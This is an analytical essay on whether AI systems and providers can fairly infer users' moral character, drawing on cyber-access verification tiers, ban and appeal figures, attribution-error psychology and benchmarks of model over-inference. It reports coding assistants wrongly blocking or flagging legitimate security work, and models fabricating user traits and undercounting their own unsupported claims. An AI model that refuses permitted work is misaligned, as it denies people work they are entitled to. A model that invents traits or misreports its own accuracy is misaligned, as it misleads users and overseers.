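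| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few exceptions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as well, plus the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Further approval | Some Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

An individual who wants Blue has to prove their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona runs the process, which includes a government ID, bank-style "know your customer" checks, and signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Since 1 October, OpenAI has also required a paid plan and a physical security key, which the user needs to sign in. The key matters because a trusted account would be worth stealing. Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the models.

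Approved users gain a lot. In OpenAI's own tests, Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Ines could get less than that from Blue today, because her access would reduce refusals on Astra only if she worked in an organisation with Red approval. On her own, she would have to use GPT-6 Sol.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), with three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Only Defense is open to individuals, who need a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access must show evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Google also puts its most capable cybersecurity configurations behind a separate tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

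In an October version of the same page, Anthropic said it might turn an organisation down based on the kind of work it does, whether Anthropic can verify it, its legal environment, its customers or the tier it wants. None of these reasons concerns the applicant's honesty. The closest requirement is that organisations in the two higher tiers must confirm that they run background checks, which leaves any judgment of individual employees to the employer.

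These schemes raise a user's trust level based on facts that someone can confirm, and lower it based on conduct that someone has to interpret. Users know about the decision to raise it because they applied, but they may learn that it was lowered only when something stops working. OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak do not offer access in return for a long clean record. OpenAI can also withdraw access from approved users who keep asking for harmful actions, and Anthropic reserves a similar right.

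A rule from February combines the two, and it seems the best idea in OpenAI's scheme. Users who often relied on high-risk dual-use capabilities had to verify their identity to keep them. Heavy use of attack tools is ambiguous, and OpenAI asked for a fact that would make it less so instead of drawing a conclusion about the user. This works only for people who can supply the fact. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and someone who is 17 or can't pay for a plan has no way to clear up the suspicion.

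People can also lose a credential without doing anything wrong. Someone who switches off the required account security, or has no qualifying key left, can lose Daybreak approval and must then verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI also removed some Blue users' access while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. An account record should therefore include the reason for a lost tier, because a reviewer who sees only "trusted access revoked" can't tell a missing key from an attempted break-in.

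### Whether "apparent intent" is a judgment of character

OpenAI wrote in February that it considers the potential for real-world harm and "the apparent intent of the user" when deciding what to do about an account. The reference to intent is the closest OpenAI comes to a character judgment in anything it has published about these safeguards.

A finding about intent, though, concerns a single act rather than a person's character. A court can find that someone meant to steal a car on a particular night without deciding that they are a thief by nature. The claim "On 9 February, Ines meant to break into a server she had no right to touch" goes further than an event record, because somebody had to infer what she meant, but evidence about that day could settle it. For example, the hospital could confirm that it owns the server and employs her, but that wouldn't show whether she is a malicious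 person.

The inference becomes a character judgment when it is no longer tied to a particular time and subject. A note of "malicious intent" on Ines's account, with no other detail, would be a reason to distrust her about anything. Most of OpenAI's penalties are narrower, since they restrict help with cybersecurity but not with recipes. A complete ban affects everything, as did the checks that OpenAI described in June, although a short delay is a very weak form of distrust.

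OpenAI's wording has shifted since February. In July, OpenAI wrote that it assesses the "overall potential for misuse from an account's behavior", which is about conduct, though it still named "signs of malicious intent" as a ground for acting. In September, the system card for Astra referred to "accounts assessed as higher risk" and, in the next sentence, to "these high risk users". The switch from accounts to users was probably unintentional, but if an account is shared or stolen, a flag that fits the account may not fit its owner.

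Anthropic bans "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier of its program. Stated intent is much easier to verify than inferred intent, because anyone can find it in the log. But the rule catches only people who announce their intent, as Robin did, so a provider that wants to stop careful attackers will sometimes have to infer it. The provider can still keep each inference attached to the request that prompted it.

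### Complaints and appeals

Developers have complained about these systems all year. Vaughan points to dozens of false-positive reports on Codex's public GitHub page. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had begun to block security work it had accepted days earlier. Tim Becker, who was using it to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. The filter had correctly identified the subject of his work but couldn't determine whether the work was legitimate.

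A warning is more serious than a blocked request because it goes on the account. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how the developer of an online business service used Codex to build a tool for exporting customer records from one internal system to another. Codex wrote the code without objection, but about a day later the developer received a "Cyber Abuse" warning. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or rule behind it. Someone replied on the forum that they would pass the feedback on. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* makes much the same complaint.

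Both posts give only the writer's side, and someone who had misused Codex might write the same thing. Still, a monitor tuned for recall would likely flag a mass export of account records, since a data thief would want one too. The complaint about missing reasons is valid whether or not the writers are innocent, because users can't check a warning against the log if they don't know which event prompted it. They can only insist that their work is respectable, which comes close to arguing about their character.

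OpenAI may offer another attempt to individuals who fail the identity check for Daybreak, but its support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card contains no count of warnings, bans or appeals, but Anthropic publishes figures on bans. According to its page about warnings and appeals, Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or because the user created the account in a country where Claude isn't available. Banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

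| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Most of the growth is very recent, as Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The totals don't separate bans by reason. Many of the 11.4 million accounts may have belonged to people in unsupported countries or to spammers who open accounts in bulk, so the figure isn't a count of dangerous users.

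Overturned bans amount to about 0.4% of all Anthropic's bans, but that would be its error rate only if everyone it wrongly banned had appealed and won. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, assuming that most appeals concerned bans from the same half-year, and many wrongly banned people presumably switched to another chatbot without appealing.

Applying the 11% appeal success rate to every ban would give about 1.2 million mistaken bans. This is probably an overestimate, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The true number most likely lies between 42,000 and 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow that range considerably by having reviewers re-examine a few thousand randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed.

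## Whether behaviour reveals lasting moral character

Most penalties on an account like Ines's affect only one kind of work. A character judgment based on Robin's request in March would also affect how the system handles the letter to the landlord in August, so it depends on premise 2, that past conduct reveals lasting dispositions.

The premise that behaviour reveals lasting moral character could be wrong because people see traits in behaviour that the situation mostly produced. It could also be wrong because broad moral traits such as dishonesty hardly exist. Psychologists have tested both possibilities in experiments, and philosophers have argued since about 2000 over what the results mean.

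### Essays and quizzes

People make an attribution error when they explain someone's behaviour by character even though the situation explains it as well or better. Psychologists also call this the fundamental attribution error or the correspondence bias. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, came across it while testing a theory that predicted a different result.

They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. In some booklets the exam question let the writer attack or defend Castro. In others it told the writer which side to take. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude by predicting how far the writer would agree with ten statements, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The average scores were:

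| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The readers allowed for the exam question, since the gap fell by half. But if they had treated an assigned essay as no evidence about its writer, the gap would have fallen to about zero. They also disagreed far more about the student who had to defend Castro than about any other student. Some took that essay nearly as the student's real opinion and others almost ignored it, so few readers gave a rating close to the average of 44.1.

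Perhaps some students had missed the instruction or didn't believe it, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment. This time the writer was a debater whose team adviser had picked the side, and some readers first had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves. Readers still tended to attribute the assigned opinion to the writer. Jones and Harris concluded that people take constraints into account but perhaps give them too little weight.

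Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977), in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, found something similar with a quiz. They assigned one student in each pair at random to write ten hard general-knowledge questions, drawing on whatever that student happened to know. The other student had to answer them and got about four right. Everyone then rated both players' general knowledge out of 100, where 50 meant an average student. In a follow-up, observers who had watched a re-enactment did the same:

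| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioners | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Contestants | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| Observers | 82.1 | 48.9 |

A questioner in a quiz who knows a lot about opera and nothing about chemistry will ask about opera. The questioners seem to have realised that choosing the topics made them look good, but the contestants and observers mostly didn't. Chat logs are also selective, though they usually make people look worse. People bring an assistant their problems, so somebody who gets on well with nine relatives and badly with one will mostly write about that one relative.

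### How much of the error survives criticism

The quiz has attracted a lot of criticism, much of it collected in Russell's (1992) master's thesis, *The Correspondence Bias*. When Sumpton and Gregson asked people to rate the players on subjects the quiz had not covered, the players received almost identical ratings. This counts against the idea that observers form a general judgment of a person's mind from ten questions. Students may also have read four out of ten as a failing mark. Russell tested this with 100 students, and the questioner's advantage disappeared when the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant got six right.

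Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, replicated the quiz effect in Australia and proposed that contestants rate the questioner highly out of modesty. Modesty could well explain the contestants' ratings, but not those of the observers, who had nothing to be modest about and gave the questioners the highest ratings.

Walker, Christenfeld and Vul raise a more serious challenge in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*. Across five studies, they found that observers do account for the advantage of asking the questions, and estimate its size surprisingly well. In their view, the observers reason properly from a slightly wrong estimate.

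Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, reached a similar view of the Castro experiment by working out what a consistent reader should conclude. Put attitudes on a line from −4 (against) to 4 (for). Let *a* be the writer's real attitude, *p* the position that somebody told the writer to take, and *s* the strength of that instruction, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). Readers seem to expect an essay somewhere between the two positions, around

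a(1 − s) + ps.

A writer whose opinion is −2 and who is told to argue for +2, at a strength of *s* = 0.5, should therefore write a neutral essay. If the essay comes out at +2 instead, a reader who believes the formula has reason to think the writer partly meant it. As *s* approaches 1, writers of every opinion become about equally likely to have written the essay, so the reader should estimate the writer's opinion from what most students think.

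Jennings had 127 students judge essays that a professor had supposedly assigned. They placed the writers at −0.56 for essays against the proposal and 1.16 for essays in favour. With the best-fitting value of *s*, 0.75, the formula gives −0.50 and 1.21. So the students' judgments were coherent, given what they believed about instructions.

The judgments are probably still wrong. Jennings cites an earlier experiment in which people read essays that other participants had actually written on instruction. The readers' guesses about the writers' beliefs were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed. Writers evidently comply with instructions more than readers expect.

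In a study by Miller, Schmidt and colleagues (1984), cited in Russell's review, 63% of people who read assigned essays said the information was no use for judging the writer, although the readers had drawn the usual conclusions from it. Psychologists explain this by the rules of ordinary conversation. People assume that an experimenter wouldn't give them an essay unless it mattered, so they look for a way to use it. A note in an account file has much the same effect. A support worker who opens Robin's account and finds the March request at the top will suppose that somebody had a reason to keep it.

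In *Errors and Mistakes* (1987), Funder objected that many psychologists had taken such laboratory errors as evidence that most of the judgments people make about each other are wrong. The experiments can't support that claim, because they put people in situations designed to mislead them. Outside the laboratory, people who speak up for a cause usually do believe in it.

The evidence shows that people tend to infer too much about someone's character when they underestimate the pressure on that person or don't know about it. It doesn't show that people are hopeless at reading one another. For a stored judgment, it matters little whether the error came from the reasoning or from the assumptions behind it, because Robin's record would be the same.

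### Why observers overlook the situation

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare judging a person to watching a balloon. A balloon that rises on a still morning probably contains helium, but on a windy day its rising tells you much less. To judge it properly you have to know about the wind and subtract its effect. With people, this can go wrong in four places:

1. The observer doesn't know about the situation. Nothing in a speech reveals the coach who ordered it.
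2. The observer knows about the situation but misjudges its force. When a researcher asked college students whether they would write an essay against their own views at an experimenter's request, nearly three quarters predicted they would refuse. In real experiments almost everybody agrees.
3. Knowing about the situation changes how the behaviour looks. Someone who has heard that a man is about to get bad news may see anxiety in a perfectly ordinary face, and then take him for an anxious person.
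4. The observer draws the conclusion about character first and corrects it too little. The first step is nearly automatic, while the correction takes effort and is easy to disrupt.

The first problem is worse with a chat log. Jones and Harris's readers knew about the exam question and still inferred too much, but someone reading Robin's log may not know about the break-up. Gilbert and Malone add that an observer needs to know how the situation looked to the person in it. If Robin believed, rightly or wrongly, that the ex was planning to take their child abroad, the March request was still a request to spy on someone, but it would be strange to call it "controlling".

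The fourth problem matters for how companies review accounts, because a moderator with two minutes for each case would struggle to do the part that takes effort.

Observers can also give too little credit to character. In a 1958 experiment that Gilbert and Malone describe, supervisors who had watched a worker closely attributed too much of the worker's honest performance to being watched, and so underestimated how honest the worker was. A provider that monitors every request could easily make the same mistake about its users, and conclude that they behave well only because of its filters.

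### What the missing actor-observer difference shows

Textbooks often pair the attribution error with the claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. For example, I might blame an uneven step when I trip but your clumsiness when you do. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry, and for decades they treated it as firmly established.

Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, reviewed the studies and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. According to a later summary by Malle and Knobe, the average effect across 173 studies in 113 articles was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model, which is well below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. However, people were more likely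 to blame bad events on character when someone else was responsible, and this pattern reversed for good events.

This result addresses a different question from the attribution error, although people sometimes cite it as a refutation. Malle's studies compare how people explain their own behaviour with how they explain someone else's. Jones and Harris measured whether readers infer an attitude from an essay that the writer had to write. All their readers were judging a stranger, so the study made no such comparison. The supplement to the meta-analysis, *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis After Full Inspection*, lists 95 plausible candidates that did not qualify, including nine excluded because they measured inferences about traits or attitudes.

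The meta-analysis therefore undermines the idea that people are generally fair to themselves and unfair to everyone else. It doesn't settle whether people infer too much from constrained behaviour, and the essay experiments are still decent evidence that they do. The exception for bad events also matters here because providers mostly keep records of misconduct.

### Whether there are traits to find

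Even an observer who made no errors could detect a moral trait only if the person had one. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) report the best-known experiment used to argue against broad moral traits. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious men have passed him by. On the way, each student came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

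What mattered most was how much of a hurry the student was in:

| What the student believed | Share who offered help |
| --- | --- |
| There was time to spare | 63% |
| It was time to go | 45% |
| They were already late | 10% |

The students' answers to questionnaires about their religious beliefs did not predict who would stop to help. Among those on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but there were so few students that the difference could easily be due to chance.

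In *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel (1968) reviewed decades of research and found that measures of a personality trait seldom correlated with behaviour in a particular situation at more than about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a questionnaire divides people into a more honest half and a less honest half, and a later test divides them into heavier and lighter cheaters, also in equal halves. With a correlation of 0.30, about 65% of the less honest half would be among the heavier cheaters, compared with about 35% of the more honest half. An insurer could profit from that difference across a million customers, but it is weak evidence that any particular customer is a cheat.

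Honesty was one of the first traits tested on a large scale. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in class, steal coins and lie. Children's conduct on one kind of test correlated with their conduct on another at only a little over 0.2.

Some philosophers concluded that ordinary talk about character rests on a mistake, a view now called situationism. Harman (1999), in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, went furthest and suggested that there may be no such thing as character, and that people believe in it largely because of the attribution error. Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, argued more carefully. He rejected "global" traits, which show up across very different situations and come bundled with other good or bad traits, but he accepted narrow ones. Someone might be reliably honest about money with friends and still lie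 to employers, and that pattern could last for decades.

If Doris is right that character traits are mostly specific to particular kinds of situation, the case for a file that says "dishonest" fails, because the label was supposed to predict behaviour across many situations. Robin's willingness to spy on a former partner might be good evidence of how Robin treats partners but poor evidence of whether Robin would be honest about a deposit.

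The situationist argument has a gap, though. Darley and Batson compared groups of students and watched each student only once. They could show that hurry changes how many people help, but they couldn't show whether the few who stopped when late would also have stopped on other days, as a consistently kind person would.

Situations also influence behaviour less than the famous experiments suggest. Funder and Ozer (1983), in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation*, converted the effects in several of these experiments, including Darley and Batson's, into correlations. The correlations were roughly 0.4, not far above the 0.30 correlation between traits and behaviour that critics used to argue against traits. Single acts are hard to predict from either traits or situations.

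### Averaging over many acts

In *The Stability of Behavior*, Epstein (1979) replied to Mischel that single acts are the wrong thing to measure, just as one question is a poor test of a student's arithmetic. Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks. One day's records predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days predicted averages over other days well.

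A formula that psychologists have used since 1910, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows why. Suppose any two acts correlate at *r*. Each act then reflects the trait to some extent, plus a lot of luck and circumstance that differs from one act to the next. If an act's total variance is 1, the trait accounts for *r* of it and everything else for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* acts leaves the trait's part alone but shrinks the rest to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The trait's share of the variance in the average, known as its reliability, is therefore

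r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With *r* = 0.2, about what Hartshorne and May found for honesty, 20 acts give 4/4.8, or 0.83:

| Number of acts | Reliability of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

This seems to support premise 2, because an assistant can easily have 20 conversations with a user, and 0.83 would be respectable for a psychological test.

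But the formula assumes that luck and circumstance differ from one act to the next. Suppose the 20 chats all come from March, when Robin was newly single, sleeping badly and furious. The break-up influenced all of them, so averaging doesn't remove its effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trait accounts for 0.2 of the variance in a single chat, the month Robin is having for 0.3, and everything else for 0.5. Twenty chats from 20 different months would give a reliability of 0.83. Twenty chats from one month would give 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/20), or 0.38, and a thousand chats from that month would raise it only to 0.40.

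An analyst who looked only at Robin's chats from March would not notice the problem. Those chats resemble each other closely, correlating at 0.5, which gives a reliability of 0.95 in the formula. But that reliability applies only to how Robin behaved in March.

Spreading the same 20 chats over four separate months would raise the figure to 0.67, so the number of different situations can matter more than the number of chats. In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency*, Mischel and Peake (1982) reported a similar pattern in real data. They measured several kinds of conscientious behaviour in students at Carleton College, such as turning up to class and handing in work on time. When they averaged repeated observations of the same behaviour, its stability over time rose to about 0.65, but the correlation between different behaviours stayed at about 0.13. A student who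 was punctual in October would probably be punctual in November, but might still keep a messy desk.

Even a very reliable average of past acts predicts the next act badly. If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.2, the average of 20 well-spread acts correlates with a single new act at about 0.41, and unlimited acts would raise that only to 0.45. A trait score would be more useful for predicting Robin's behaviour over the next five years, but an assistant usually has to decide about single requests.

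The file is also a biased sample of Robin's behaviour. Epstein's averages covered ordinary days, good and bad, but a safety system keeps only the requests it flagged. It leaves out the evenings when Robin could have pried into something and asked about cooking instead. The formula therefore doesn't apply to Robin's twenty flagged requests.

### Traits as ranges and mixtures

Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, showed how both camps could be right. Several times a day for about two weeks, participants reported how they were behaving at that moment, such as how talkative, hard-working or friendly they were being. Each person's behaviour varied widely, and a typical introvert was quite extraverted several times a week. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is the whole distribution of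 a person's behaviour, which has a stable centre.

On this view, one nasty request is weak evidence of how a person usually behaves, since nearly everyone is nasty sometimes. Fleeson studied general personality traits using people's reports about themselves, so the results may not fully apply to honesty, which people have reasons to overstate.

The evidence on honesty is better. *Who Lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed experiments in which thousands of participants could win money by lying. People lied more often if they scored low on Honesty-Humility, a personality scale that measures traits such as sincerity and lack of greed. This is about the strongest support that premise 2 has, because it links a general moral trait to real dishonesty. However, the link is a tendency across many people, and the researchers measured the trait with a questionnaire designed for the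 purpose rather than inferring it from an old request for help.

The philosopher Christian Miller (2014), in *Character and Moral Psychology*, thinks most people have real and lasting moral traits that are neither virtues nor vices, which he calls mixed traits. A person may have a standing tendency to cheat when they would benefit and nobody will notice, but also an equally real wish to think of themselves as honest. Which has more influence depends on the circumstances, so the person cheats a little in one setting and not at all in another. Some of the evidence on cheating is now in doubt. In one well-known experiment, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less, but the effect did not appear in a large 2018 replication. Miller's case doesn't depend on that result, and the general finding that people cheat a little, but rarely as much as they could, is well supported.

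If Miller is right, most people are neither honest nor dishonest, so either label would misdescribe most of a provider's users, however carefully the provider applied it. An accurate description of Robin might be "pries when frightened of losing someone, otherwise respects privacy". Mischel himself came to a similar view. He and Shoda showed that children at a summer camp had stable "if-then" patterns. One child might lash out when adults gave warnings but not when other children teased, while another did the reverse, though both were about equally aggressive on average. A conditional description of Robin is still a claim about character, but a narrow one that specifies when to expect trouble. To write it, the system would need to know what was happening in Robin's life at the time of each request.

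Together, the replies to situationism support the existence of lasting traits, but not premise 2 in the form the argument needs. People differ in honesty, and the differences persist. But judging how honest one person is requires observing many acts in many settings, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

### How people judge moral character

People form views about each other's morals on much less evidence than that, and they care about morals more than almost anything else in a person. Earlier researchers had often grouped moral traits, such as honesty and fairness, with warm ones, such as sociability and cheerfulness. In *Moral Character Predominates in Person Perception and Evaluation*, Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014) separated the two and found that, in most settings, the moral traits did more to determine whether people had a good impression of somebody. This held for people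 the participants knew, imaginary people, and dead people they judged from newspaper obituaries.

That gives a moral label in a file a strong influence on whoever reads it. A reader who learns that Robin is disorganised and dishonest will remember "dishonest". People also tend to treat one bad act as more revealing than one good one. There is some logic to this, because liars tell the truth most of the time, while honest people are not expected to lie. Robin could send a hundred considerate messages after March and still be judged by the request.

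People are more forgiving than this suggests in at least one respect, though. In *Beliefs About Bad People Are Volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) had participants predict the choices of two strangers, who repeatedly decided whether to give another person painful electric shocks in return for money. One would do it for little, while the other demanded much more. Participants were less certain about the character of the worse stranger, and changed their minds about that stranger faster when new choices didn't fit. The researchers suggest that this is useful, because giving up on someone after a bad start would end relationships that might still recover.

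People's moral impressions are therefore less dangerous than they might be, since a bad first impression can fade. But the participants' beliefs stayed open to change because they saw one choice after another and learned each time whether they had guessed right. A stored description such as "controlling and dishonest" doesn't weaken with time, and if it makes the assistant more guarded, Robin gets fewer chances to do anything that would count against it.

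A provider could copy the human pattern by giving every entry an expiry date or taking later conduct into account, which is easier when the records describe dated events. Language models may form impressions differently from people, so separate evidence is needed on what they infer about users.

### What a chat log leaves out

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers knew who wrote the essay, who gave the instruction and whether the student stopped to help. A chat log shows only what somebody typed, and very different people can type the same words.

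Fiction is the most familiar case. A novelist writing a thriller may ask, in the narrator's voice, how to get into a girlfriend's phone. The novelist may not mention the book, and a stalker could claim to be writing one. The AI system is then like someone reading an essay from the Castro experiment without knowing whether the writer was assigned that position in an exam question.

Curiosity is probably more common. People watch a documentary about a poisoner and want to know how the poison works, or wonder whether a neighbour could read their messages. An assistant makes idle questions unusually easy to ask, since no other person is there to judge them. This weakens the link between asking and intending, and people don't always do what they intend. Hartshorne and May recorded whether a child cheated, but Robin's log can't show whether Robin went on to read the messages or felt ashamed and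 dropped the idea.

Many people also ask on behalf of someone else. A woman whose sister has just left a violent husband might ask how a man could secretly track a phone, because she wants to check her sister's. A teacher might paste in a pupil's alarming message to find out how to respond. If a summary leaves out the sister or the pupil, the user's file will describe the wrong person, and it may attribute the abuser's traits to someone trying to stop him.

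An assistant can clear up some of this by asking a question. If people answer honestly, asking "Is this for your own phone?" would often distinguish the worried sister from the jealous ex. The answer would help the assistant handle the request, and the assistant could add it to the event record with the date. It would add little to a judgment of character, because even a truthful answer describes only one evening.

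Shared accounts are harder to judge because more evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose Robin and a housemate both use the assistant on the same laptop. Robin writes patient letters to a difficult landlord, while the housemate asks how to get into other people's phones. Averaging works for one person because their good and bad days cancel out, leaving their typical behaviour. Here the chats come from two people, so after a few hundred of them the system would have a very reliable average that fell somewhere between the two and described neither.

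## What language models infer about their users

Even if only Robin uses the account and people have lasting moral traits, the argument for character judgments still depends on premise 3, that the system can accurately infer those traits from what people type. A good memory isn't enough for this, because the system has to work out something the user never said.

A system can remember that Robin asked on 12 March how to read a former partner's messages, but it would have to infer that Robin is controlling. Even a model with perfect recall of every conversation could therefore be wrong about Robin, so high scores on memory tests give little support to premise 3.

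### Profiles built from three facts

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested how much models infer beyond what users tell them. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the model sees only three facts the user has mentioned. For one user, these are that they work as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and have a cat that knocked over a coffee.

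The model then has to write the user a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday present, describe the user's home, and name what stresses the user most. Twelve models from seven families made 143,616 claims about the users in the process. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge and put each claim into one of four classes. The last column applies the same classes to Robin:

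| Class | Meaning | Example from the benchmark | Example for Robin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Enjoys rock climbing (the user said so) | Asked how to read a former partner's messages |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | May be a night owl (was watching anime at 4am) | Still has strong feelings about the former partner |
| Stereotype | Applies a belief about a group | Has a modern, functional flat (is a software engineer) | Drinks too much (is newly single) |
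| Fabricated | Has no support in what the user said | Wants to meet someone adventurous (mentioned climbing and a cat) | Lies to friends and employers |

Stereotypes and fabrications together make up over-inference, which is any claim about a user that goes beyond what the user's words support. A model's over-inference rate is

(stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims.

The rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. Fabrications outnumbered stereotypes by about three to one. Only 24% to 31% of a model's claims repeated something the user had said.

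One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. That is reassuring, although the judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of over-inference. Sun and colleagues left a check with a second judge to future work. Stronger models have since come out and may over-infer less.

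The rates sound worse than they are, because over-inference isn't the same as error. The judge classified claims only by their support, so "has a modern flat" counts against a model even if the user's flat is modern. The tasks also invite guessing. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from a cat and a cup of coffee, and the prompt told the models to be specific. The rate depended a lot on the task:

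| Task | Over-inference rate |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Name the user's main source of stress | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend away | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present | 27.0% |

Models were far more careful when the researchers asked them only to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. "Incorrect" and "unsupported" are different measures, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the models can evidently limit their claims to what the evidence supports when asked about it directly.

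None of the tasks asked whether a user was honest or kind, so the benchmark tests premise 3 only indirectly. The closest task was writing a letter of recommendation. Readers expect such letters to describe achievements, and the models invented some, such as mentoring junior colleagues. Fabrications made up 40% of the claims in the letters. Readers expect a file on a user's risk to describe faults, so a model writing one might similarly invent a record of manipulation.

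### Whether models can check their own guesses

An obvious remedy is to have the model check its claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues had each model sort the claims in its own responses into the same four classes, then compared its over-inference rate with the judge's. These are five of the 12 models:

| Model | Rate by the model's own count | Rate by the judge's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
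| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Among the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. The rank correlation between the number of claims reported and the number made was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed and 0 would mean no relation.

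This correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relation. Removing just two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, weakens the correlation in the published figures to −0.33.

This is probably because models differ in strictness. A model that labels nearly every guess "reasonable" will report few problems, however many unsupported claims it makes. Providers therefore shouldn't choose a model because it reports few unsupported claims. This holds even if the true correlation is zero.

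Self-checks work better within a single model. When one response came from the half of a model's responses with more over-inference and another from the half with less, the model's own count identified the worse one 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. That could help a provider decide which entries a person should review first. A figure such as "78% likely to be dishonest" still wouldn't be meaningful until someone measured how often that model is right when it reports 78%.

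### How a guess turns into a memory

If the software saves an inference from one session without recording its source, the model can't distinguish it in later sessions from something the user said.

Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot on how such guesses build up. In each of eight rounds, a model received a new message from the user and updated a stored profile with separate fields for observations, personality traits, predictions and other items. GPT-5.5's profiles held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. In one profile, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user wrote in round 7 about visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

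The pilot used only two personas. Its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so it's unsurprising that the profiles grew. But two models did not follow this instruction and removed 70% to 82% of entries each round.

But the prompt allowed models to delete entries that the user contradicted, and the researchers never saw a model drop an inference for that reason. I take this more seriously than the totals, even though two personas can't have offered many contradictions.

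*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found a related problem in a much bigger simulation. It simulated 300 users with attributes from US census records, such as income, disability and health insurance. Each user had 80 conversations with each of four assistant models.

After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary for its memory, with instructions to record only what the user had said. The summaries still included things that the assistant had assumed and the user hadn't corrected. For example, a real person who gets a useful answer about a tax form might not correct the assistant's mistaken assumption that they have a husband.

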